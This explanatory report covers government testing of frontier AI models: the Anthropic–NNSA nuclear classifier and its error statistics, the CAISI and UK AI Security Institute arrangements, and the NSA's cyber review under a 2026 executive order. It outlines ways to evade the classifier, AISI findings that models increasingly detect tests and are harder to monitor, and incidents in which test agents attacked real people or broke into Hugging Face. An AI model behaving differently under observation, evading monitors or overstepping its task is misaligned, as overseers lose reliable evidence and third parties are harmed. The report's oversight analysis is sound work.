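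Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and tested it with the NNSA on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that the agency supplied. Real conversations would have made the best test, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

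This procedure let the NNSA correct the classifier without explaining its reasons, but it also makes the final score less impressive. Each time developers adjust a classifier after seeing its mistakes, it gets better at the kind of prompt in the test but may not improve as much on others. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, but Anthropic's own account mentions only the testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the score would overstate the classifier's accuracy further.

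### The filter on real conversations

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental safeguard. It soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with what it calls hierarchical summarisation, a step that reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment sites may look suspicious on its own but ordinary when read with dozens of others about the same week's headlines.

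Anthropic made the final decision that these conversations were harmless. It does not mention NNSA staff reading any of them, and the privacy concern that led to synthetic prompts would make that difficult. The people who see the conversations may therefore lack the secret knowledge that NNSA staff have and that the hardest cases require.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from members of the company's red team, who sent them to Claude during routine tests and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red team was not writing prompts for this classifier. But the prompts were meant to look concerning, while a real weapon-builder would try to look like a student. Anthropic did not report how many real weapon-builders, if any, the classifier had found.

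### What the accuracy figures show

In the preliminary test on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and mislabelled the rest as benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

These percentages imply that about 85 of the slightly more than 300 prompts were benign. Every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, so the misses were 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning and 27 per cent benign. For example, 231 concerning prompts with 12 misses and 85 benign prompts with no false alarms would reproduce all the published figures.

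By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score on 85 benign prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3.5 per cent, or one prompt in 28. If the true rate is *f* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no false alarms on *n* benign prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent, the usual cutoff, when *f* is about 3/*n*, which gives the 3.5 per cent figure for 85 prompts.

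An error rate of that size matters a great deal when almost everyone is innocent. Suppose that Anthropic ran the classifier on ten million conversations and that ten of them were concerning. At the rate measured in the test, it would catch nine or ten of those. The number of false alarms would depend on a rate that the test hardly pins down:

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms in ten million conversations | Flags for each concerning conversation caught |
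|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 350,000 | about 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1,060 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about 12 |

In the worst of these cases, one person spending a minute on each flag would take nearly three working years to review them all. The 96 per cent accuracy figure does not reflect this workload, because nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, while almost no real conversations are.

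The worst case is probably too pessimistic. Most people who use Claude are asking about code, homework or recipes, and a nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag them. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, so the 3.5 per cent limit makes more sense for conversations about those subjects. If one in a thousand of the ten million conversations were about a nuclear subject, there would be 10,000 of them. A false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent would produce 350 false alarms, or about 38 flags for each concerning conversation caught. A small team could read all the flagged conversations in a day or two. Hierarchical summarisation would reduce the number further, but it might also clear a conversation that deserved attention, and Anthropic has not published the error rate for this step.

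Anthropic could narrow the range without revealing any secrets by counting the conversations the classifier had checked and the flags that turned out to be wrong. To show by the same method that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million benign conversations without a false alarm. That is far more than anyone could write for a test, but not many for a popular chatbot. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it gave no such count.

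The other kind of mistake, missing a concerning conversation, is much harder to measure on real traffic because a missed conversation looks like all the others. The 94.8 per cent figure comes from about 230 synthetic prompts, a sample small enough that the true rate for prompts of that kind could be anywhere from 91 to 97 per cent. The rate could be far lower for people who disguise what they want. The classifier also misses any conversation it isn't run on. If it were run on a tenth of the traffic, it would on average catch only about one of the ten concerning conversations in the example.

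### Whether the filter is needed

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a more basic objection. She has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". According to the institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

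Her premise is plausible, since the government does not provide weapon designs for training chatbots. But her conclusion follows only if a model must contain secrets to help someone build a weapon, and people have made progress without them. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also worked without secret information, and a model could help someone else put the same kind of public material together.

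In the 2024 memorandum, the White House stated that AI systems had already shown they could draw new insight from redacted and anonymised data. It told the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to consider what this meant for their decisions about declassifying documents. A capable reader may be able to work out a blacked-out number from the surrounding pages. If a model can do the same, it may reveal secrets that were never in its training data.

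The reply to Khlaaf also has a weakness. If a student could design a weapon from library books in 1976, a determined person can presumably do so now with a search engine, so the model may add little. It might still save months of reading or let a less able person succeed, but the Phillips case is not evidence of either.

The classifier could also be useful even if Khlaaf is right about what Claude knows. It flags people who seem to want a weapon, who may be dangerous even if the model's answers are useless. Anthropic could close the account or look at what else the person had asked. This would be surveillance as well as a safeguard, and its value would depend heavily on the false-alarm rate.

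The NNSA's test results would be the most direct evidence on Khlaaf's objection. If cleared staff questioned Claude for a year and learned that it could offer nothing beyond what a good library has, she is largely right, and the filter is a precaution against future models. If they found that it could reliably put together the harder steps, she is wrong. The decision to build a filter does not show which of these they found, because a cautious company might have built one in either case.

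### What outsiders have been unable to test

Independent researchers cannot repeat the classifier's test because they lack the indicator list and the synthetic prompts. They also have no published results from anyone who tried to evade the classifier. An attacker might describe a weapons problem as a reactor problem, write in a less common language, or spread the questions over several accounts so no single conversation looked alarming. Outsiders could try many of these methods with nuclear questions that are already public if Anthropic let them see which conversations the classifier flagged.

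Giving everyone that access would be a mistake, because a person who could see whether each prompt triggered the classifier could reword the prompt until it didn't, and learn something about what is on the NNSA's list. A classifier that flags prompts without alerting the user reveals less than one that visibly blocks replies, but the user may have the answer before anyone reads the flag. Anthropic said its nuclear classifier monitors traffic but did not explain how quickly staff act on what it finds.

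Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt the tool. Even if all the large companies adopted it, the filter would cover only models that people use through a company's own service, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

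## Civilian testing institutes that work with security agencies

The NNSA tested Claude under its own partnership with Anthropic. The leading American developers also have agreements with CAISI, a civilian US institute that receives their models and brings in specialists from the security agencies when a test requires them. Britain's AI Security Institute works similarly.

In this arrangement, a weapons laboratory judges a model's answers to questions whose correct answers are secret, which a testing institute cannot do. The institute contributes engineers who know how to get the best performance out of a new language model, and the laboratory may have few of these. Developers also avoid negotiating separately with every agency that wants to examine their models.

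### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, launched the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024 and chaired it. The taskforce's founding members included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks.

NIST tasked the members with lending expertise and equipment, developing new tests together, and carrying out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

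No single agency knows enough to cover all of this. For example, the taskforce might want to find out whether a model could help someone sabotage a water company. CISA might know which control systems water companies use, and the NSA might know how foreign hackers have tried to get into them. A national laboratory might have the same equipment on a test bench, and CAISI's engineers would run the model.

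Some of the taskforce members' representatives are not weapons specialists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten national laboratories on the taskforce, named a research psychologist who led its work on AI literacy and a scientist who ran its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). They may be very good at designing a fair test, but they would probably need a colleague with weapons expertise to mark an answer about plutonium.

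### CAISI's agreements with developers

Developers sign their agreements with CAISI, not with the taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These agreements provide for tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research.

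Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, so some of CAISI's work may involve no secrets.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month if all of them came after the first agreements. NIST did not break the figure down, so it could include both long investigations with cleared specialists and quick runs of automated questions. NIST also did not say how many of the evaluations led a developer to change something.

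CAISI can test a model without the developer's agreement if anyone can download its weights. It evaluated one such model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that the model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. As a Commerce Department body, CAISI has an obvious interest in finding that a foreign competitor's product is worse, but it published the evaluation, so DeepSeek's defenders could at least look for mistakes in it.

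### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer can switch off the classifiers around a model, or supply a version that was not trained to refuse, so that CAISI can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

This is worth knowing even if no customer ever uses that version. Someone may discover a jailbreak after release, or thieves may steal the model and remove its safeguards. A developer also needs to know how dangerous the underlying model is before deciding how much to spend on protecting it.

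A test of this kind doesn't measure the protection that the safeguards provide. In a simple calculation, if *u* is the uplift from the unprotected model and *s* is the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards, the remaining uplift is *s* × *u*. In the invented example at the start, the model raised an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous step from 2 to 5 per cent, so *u* is three percentage points. If one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, the average uplift falls to 0.3 points. CAISI can estimate *u* by testing the unprotected model, but it would have to attack the ordinary version to estimate *s*.

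The multiplication also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards gain no more from the model than anyone else would. They may well gain more, since someone clever enough to find a jailbreak is probably better at using the answers. If that tenth of attackers gained ten points each, the average uplift would be one point, more than three times the simple estimate.

The unprotected model's score may be too low to serve as an upper limit on the danger. If the developer has reduced the safeguards without removing them, the model may still refuse some questions or give less complete answers than it could. Testers also have limited time, while users have months to find better prompts and connect the model to better tools.

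Testers also cannot learn from such a test who will try to misuse the product, or whether the developer would notice. For that they would need the developer's records of accounts and bans, and perhaps intelligence about the people behind the accounts.

Removing the safeguards makes secrecy more important because the model may then produce complete and correct instructions. Testers want to know whether it can, but nobody should publish the instructions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN another example of a test that only a government can run properly, which is checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold's account of Washington's attempts to oversee AI, quotes Adler calling CAISI "essential" for this work and saying the government has not used it fully.

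### The British institute and the intelligence agencies

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It has closer personal ties to intelligence than CAISI does. According to the institute, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its advisory board includes national security figures and machine learning researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's roughly 100 employees came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

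The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* names the defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, as partners that work closely with the institute. They help monitor new developments and deal with cyber threats. The government has not explained how they divide the work on a particular test, so it is hard to know whether an NCSC specialist typically writes the questions, marks the answers or just reads the report.

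An accident in 2026 made the NCSC's role clearer. The institute was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the NCSC then helped the institute improve its security. Staff tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how they designed the tests. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing. An intelligence agency that had the same accident in a classified test might never have told the public.

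The institute also tests safeguards by attacking them. In voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, its specialists look for jailbreaks and other weaknesses that the companies can then fix. This provides some of the evidence that testing a model without safeguards leaves out.

### What the British institute publishes

On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results on how easily other software can monitor AI agents, along with a technical report. Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading the second model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from pre-release tests of models that several of the properties monitors depend on were weakening.

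In tests of whether a then-unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2 would behave as Anthropic intended, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the figure weakens any reassuring result from the same tests. The institute published the figure anyway, so other researchers can take it into account when they read Anthropic's claims about the model.

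That evaluation was mainly about models that misbehave on their own, although a company might also use a monitor to catch an agent carrying out a user's cyberattack. The institute also publishes figures on misuse risk. In 2026 it found that the cyber abilities of open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Through most of 2025, the AI Security Institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

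The midpoint of the range has therefore fallen from eight months to five and a half. When a developer puts strong safeguards on a closed model with new hacking skills, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards. Software companies can use this estimate for planning without seeing the test questions.

Other results are less detailed. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Capture the Flag exercises and on multi-step simulated attacks, in which each step depends on the success of the one before. It reported that the model continued the trend of improvement on the exercises and did significantly better than earlier models on the simulations.

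According to The Star, the institute has got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It can warn the public without publishing the prompts or the instructions, which would help people trying to make such weapons. Readers then have to trust its judgement that the instructions were dangerous, much as they have to trust the NNSA about Claude. Unlike the NNSA, the institute has published enough other work for outsiders to judge how careful it is.

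It also works with the security agencies to prepare for new threats, and the public cannot tell how much of that work it leaves out of its reports.

### How the two institutes compare

The British institute now has the more stable position, though neither institute can make a developer cooperate.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The head of NIST, as acting director | An interim director from GCHQ |
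| Cleared reviewers | Experts from the taskforce's agencies; NIST has given no figure for CAISI's own staff | Probably many of its own staff, given their backgrounds, as well as partners in the NCSC and defence science |
| Can developers refuse? | Yes, but the US government has other powers over them | Yes |
| Readers of the results | Officials and the developer | Officials, the developer and, for many results, the public |

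*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The refusal was evidently not total, since the institute has published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that an institute built around early access is in a weak position when it depends on the companies' goodwill.

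The AI Security Institute does not appear to want a regulator's powers. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop good practice with the industry. If the institute were more demanding, fewer American companies might send it their models.

CAISI can also ask only for voluntary cooperation, but it is part of a government that can restrict American companies' exports, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse. However, other parts of the government hold that power, and CAISI does not control how they use it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked it in 2026, and that the tests had little apparent influence on the decision.

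The British institute also has much more funding than CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer includes a loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million for the year. It puts British funding at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. CAISI has about 30 staff, and the British institute has more than three times as many.

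Transformer suggests that this difference is visible in the companies' safety reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. This is some evidence of a difference, but CAISI may have found problems that secrecy rules kept out of the reports. The two institutes also have an agreement to share research and testing, so some of the British findings may be useful to American officials.

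### The dispute over who leads US testing

In spring 2026, officials in Washington began to argue over whether CAISI should lead the government's testing. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly, and national security officials wanted a larger role in assessing such models. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. A person quoted by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides.

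Within days of announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI took the announcement off its website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that staff received the instruction to remove it without an explanation. In August, Gold's sources said that the instruction had come from the White House, which thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order that President Trump was planning to sign. They also said that the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. The restriction on meetings is awkward because CAISI chairs an interagency taskforce, though it is unclear whether it applied to the taskforce's own meetings.

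The intelligence agencies' claim to lead rests on their knowledge of cyberattacks. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) thinks Cairncross's proposal made a lot of sense for this reason, but objects to giving the agencies sole charge because models may also help people make biological and chemical weapons, which the NSA knows much less about. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access to models with hacking abilities, but he wanted the Commerce Department involved too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

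CAISI's supporters point to its engineers and its existing agreements. Some told Gold that no other agency had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Much of the industry also prefers CAISI. Companies may admire its expertise, but they also have an interest in having a reviewer that can't order them to do anything.

Cairncross's office also had weaknesses. Frazier (2026) notes in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that Cairncross told senators he had no technical background in cyber, and that the office's influence depends heavily on the President's confidence. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. The office had 85 employees, nearly three times as many as the centre doing the tests.

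The White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the newest agreements because an order was coming. Trump then withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly argued for a delay because the companies were already cooperating voluntarily, and gave their agreements with CAISI as an example.

The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as especially capable in cyber. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

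Meanwhile, CAISI lost two directors. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

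By October the White House was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, while a Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run CAISI. If the Commerce official is right, Lutnick offered to share control before the fight became public in May. Both officials had reason to make their own side look cooperative.

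Critics of the change told the Associated Press, in a report ABC News carried in November, that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more attention and money. CISA, a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, also seems to have lost influence. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found no sign of CISA in the White House's new Super Intelligence taskforce.

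Transformer reported in July that the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would write CAISI's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department because the Commerce Department mainly promotes economic growth. A move to the Energy Department would put CAISI in the same department as the NNSA.

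## The NSA's classified benchmark and the 30-day review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave national security officials the main role in testing AI models for hacking ability. Its third section required them to build a secret test within 60 days, use it to pick out the most capable models, and offer developers a voluntary government review of those models before release. The section is fewer than 400 words long, and officials put the working details in a separate document, usually called the framework, which the White House has kept private.

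### Mythos and the May draft

The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic shared a preview with about 150 participants in cyber defence, hoping they would patch the flaws before hackers learned of them. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the White House was planning a testing role for the NSA as it worked out how to deal with such models. Trump's order made Anthropic's improvised arrangement a general procedure and gave the government access first.

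Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. That draft leaked, and Gizmodo published it in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Its third section is almost the same as the signed order's. It would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and Trump cut this to 30. He also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the test's builders must consult. The draft had required them to consult the head of NIST, who works under the secretary, but not the secretary.

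The lobbying firm BGR identifies the same two changes and reports that some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. BGR's Sean Cooksey was less impressed, saying that Sacks had held up the order and Trump had then signed "practically the same document".

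The clause that rules out mandatory licensing had the same wording in the May draft, although Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as new. The clause is therefore weak evidence that the administration became more cautious about regulation between the two versions.

### Who builds the test and who applies it

Three department heads share responsibility for building the test: the Treasury Secretary; the Defense Secretary (whom the order calls the Secretary of War), acting through the NSA's director; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST. CAISI could therefore contribute to the test's design through NIST, its parent body, but the order never names it.

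The same officials must set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The White House then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, the phrase refers only to the threshold. DiMolfetta takes it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold, which is probably right, since the order gives that job to nobody else. The director must consult the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and CISA. The Treasury and Commerce Departments, which helped build the test, are not on this list.

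Just Security argues that hacking is a good place to start because it is easier to measure than other dangers. A model either exploits a real flaw or it doesn't. This is true of a single attempt, but setting a threshold requires more judgement. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 1 per cent of its attempts. If testers average over all attempts, it scores 1 per cent. If they give it a hundred independent attempts and count any success as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who could afford many attempts would care more about the second figure. The NSA could put this model on either side of a threshold by choosing how to count, and outsiders would not know which method it had used.

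A fixed test also goes out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that the newest models were becoming too capable for the usual ways of measuring these abilities. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer show which one is more dangerous. The order requires officials to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, so they can add harder tasks.

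The number of models the threshold should catch is less clear. In remarks collected in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the order, Sacks says officials agreed that it would apply only to a real jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The order's text contains no such limit. Once a developer's best model has passed a fixed level of ability, its routine updates will normally pass it too. By August, several developers had models with abilities similar to Mythos's. The NSA could keep the threshold near the level that caused the alarm in April and cover most new frontier models, or it could raise the threshold and leave out models as capable as the one Anthropic withheld.

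### One model's path through the review

Suppose an American company finishes training a closed model called Kestrel at the end of August and hopes to sell it from mid-October. The company has run its own hacking tests on Kestrel and can compare the results with what Anthropic has published about Mythos. But it does not know the threshold for a covered frontier model, so it has to ask the government whether Kestrel is one.

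The order allows for this question but sets no deadline for an answer, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out when Trump signed it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, noted that most staff at AI developers lack clearances, so the researchers training a model may not know whether it falls under the order. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials should at least publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation and their standard of evidence, while keeping the test's technical details secret. The company would then know what to look for in its own results.

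The company could also decide not to ask. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, told developers, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order does let the NSA designate a model without the developer's consent. But the agency can hardly benchmark a model it doesn't have, so the company could in practice delay the label until release by not sharing Kestrel. After that, the NSA could buy access like any other customer.

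If the company does ask, officials would normally have to test Kestrel to find out whether it is a covered frontier model. The order provides for up to 30 days of access to covered models, but it does not settle whether this first test counts towards the 30 days. The company should ask about that, and about which version of Kestrel to hand over, because a version that refuses hacking requests could score well below the threshold.

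Suppose that the NSA's director designates Kestrel. The company then knows that the government would like access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The order sets no minimum, so the company could offer a week and still take part. It can ask for terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and on how officials may use the model. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more searching questions from officials about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

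The company may not learn much by the end of the access period. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to explain a designation or list the weaknesses they found. It also does not provide for a pass or fail result. If the NSA found that Kestrel could break into a well-defended network, the company would have to ask what the agency wanted it to do. Ball makes a similar complaint, asking what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. One possible answer is that they could protect their own systems, which would be useful to the country even if Kestrel stayed unchanged.

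Next, the company and the government choose the trusted partners who will get Kestrel before the public. Under the order, this early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing partners. Some may be quite small, because another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable security tools, including covered models. The company knows which customers it would pick, but it has to ask whether the government agrees, and Chilson found no deadline for that answer either. The order also doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

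The order also doesn't set the length of the partner phase. The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, not when it is released to the public, as much of the press reported. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the wait before a model reaches the open market can therefore be longer than 30 days. If the NSA took two weeks to designate Kestrel and used the full 30 days, and the partners then had it for four weeks, the process would take 72 days. A company that asked on 1 September could release Kestrel on 12 November, about four weeks later than it had hoped. Sacks's claim that developers can comply without delay is true only if they overlap the review with work they would be doing anyway.

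The company could also release Kestrel in mid-October whatever the government thought. Trump's order says the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and they can still use other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Kestrel's developer would probably remember this when deciding whether to volunteer.

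### What is known of the August framework

The White House met its own deadline. According to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official told Axios that the framework was complete by 1 August and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies as attending. She calls the document a draft and is unsure whether it was final, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. Perhaps the text was complete but officials expected to revise it.

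Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about these meetings. By their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the document does not clearly define either of the last two terms. If this is accurate, the framework differs from the order, which tests only for cyber ability and whose text does not distinguish between closed and open models. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so a model could stop being covered when a competitor released a better one, even if it was just as dangerous as before.

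Several offices would take part in the review. According to Axios, officials would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit which employees could use it, and log their access in detail. These precautions make sense because anyone who stole Kestrel during the review would have a powerful hacking tool before most defenders did. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

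Axios also reported that officials encouraged the companies to submit models close to their public form instead of early versions. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to act on the results. The order refers to models "under development", which suggests that its drafters expected some earlier contact.

Several outlets have reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios, it explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports, citing people familiar with the August meeting, that the administration might include them later, but hers is the only report of this. She also reports that some in the industry thought officials had given them little guidance at the meeting, while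 others attributed this to the framework still evolving.

A company that was not at the meeting had even less information. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes worry among smaller and open-source developers that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules. If Kestrel's developer had not been invited, it would have to rely on the order and on press reports that partly contradict each other.

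By late August the NSA was talking to the leading developers. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", which goes much further than the review of a few exceptional models that Sacks described. But Kosiba may not have been talking only about the review. DiMolfetta points out that access could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting a model for security testing of classified networks. Kosiba did not say that any developer had supplied a model under the framework, or that the programme was fully running.

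Neither the order nor the Congressional Research Service's analysis of it gives a figure for the total cost of this work. Agencies have to pay for it out of their existing budgets, and the Service found it unclear what resources they would have for developing the benchmark. Treasury, which leads a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws under the same order, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is the cost of publishing the order, which the Defense Department pays.

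### What the review leaves out

The order's benchmark covers only one kind of misuse, hacking. A model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI or the NNSA might still test such a model under their own agreements. The broader definition that Axios reported might bring it into the framework, but the NSA's benchmark would not measure its biological risk.

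A review tied to release also misses what happens before a developer plans a release. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had loosened their safeguards for the test, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. The break-in was an accident, but a thief or a dishonest employee could also misuse a model that early. Under the order, a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use would have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

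The exclusion of open-weight models leaves a larger gap. If Kestrel turned out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer could strengthen the safeguards or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a check before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. In 2026, the British AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its April abilities between August and November, with no review under this framework.

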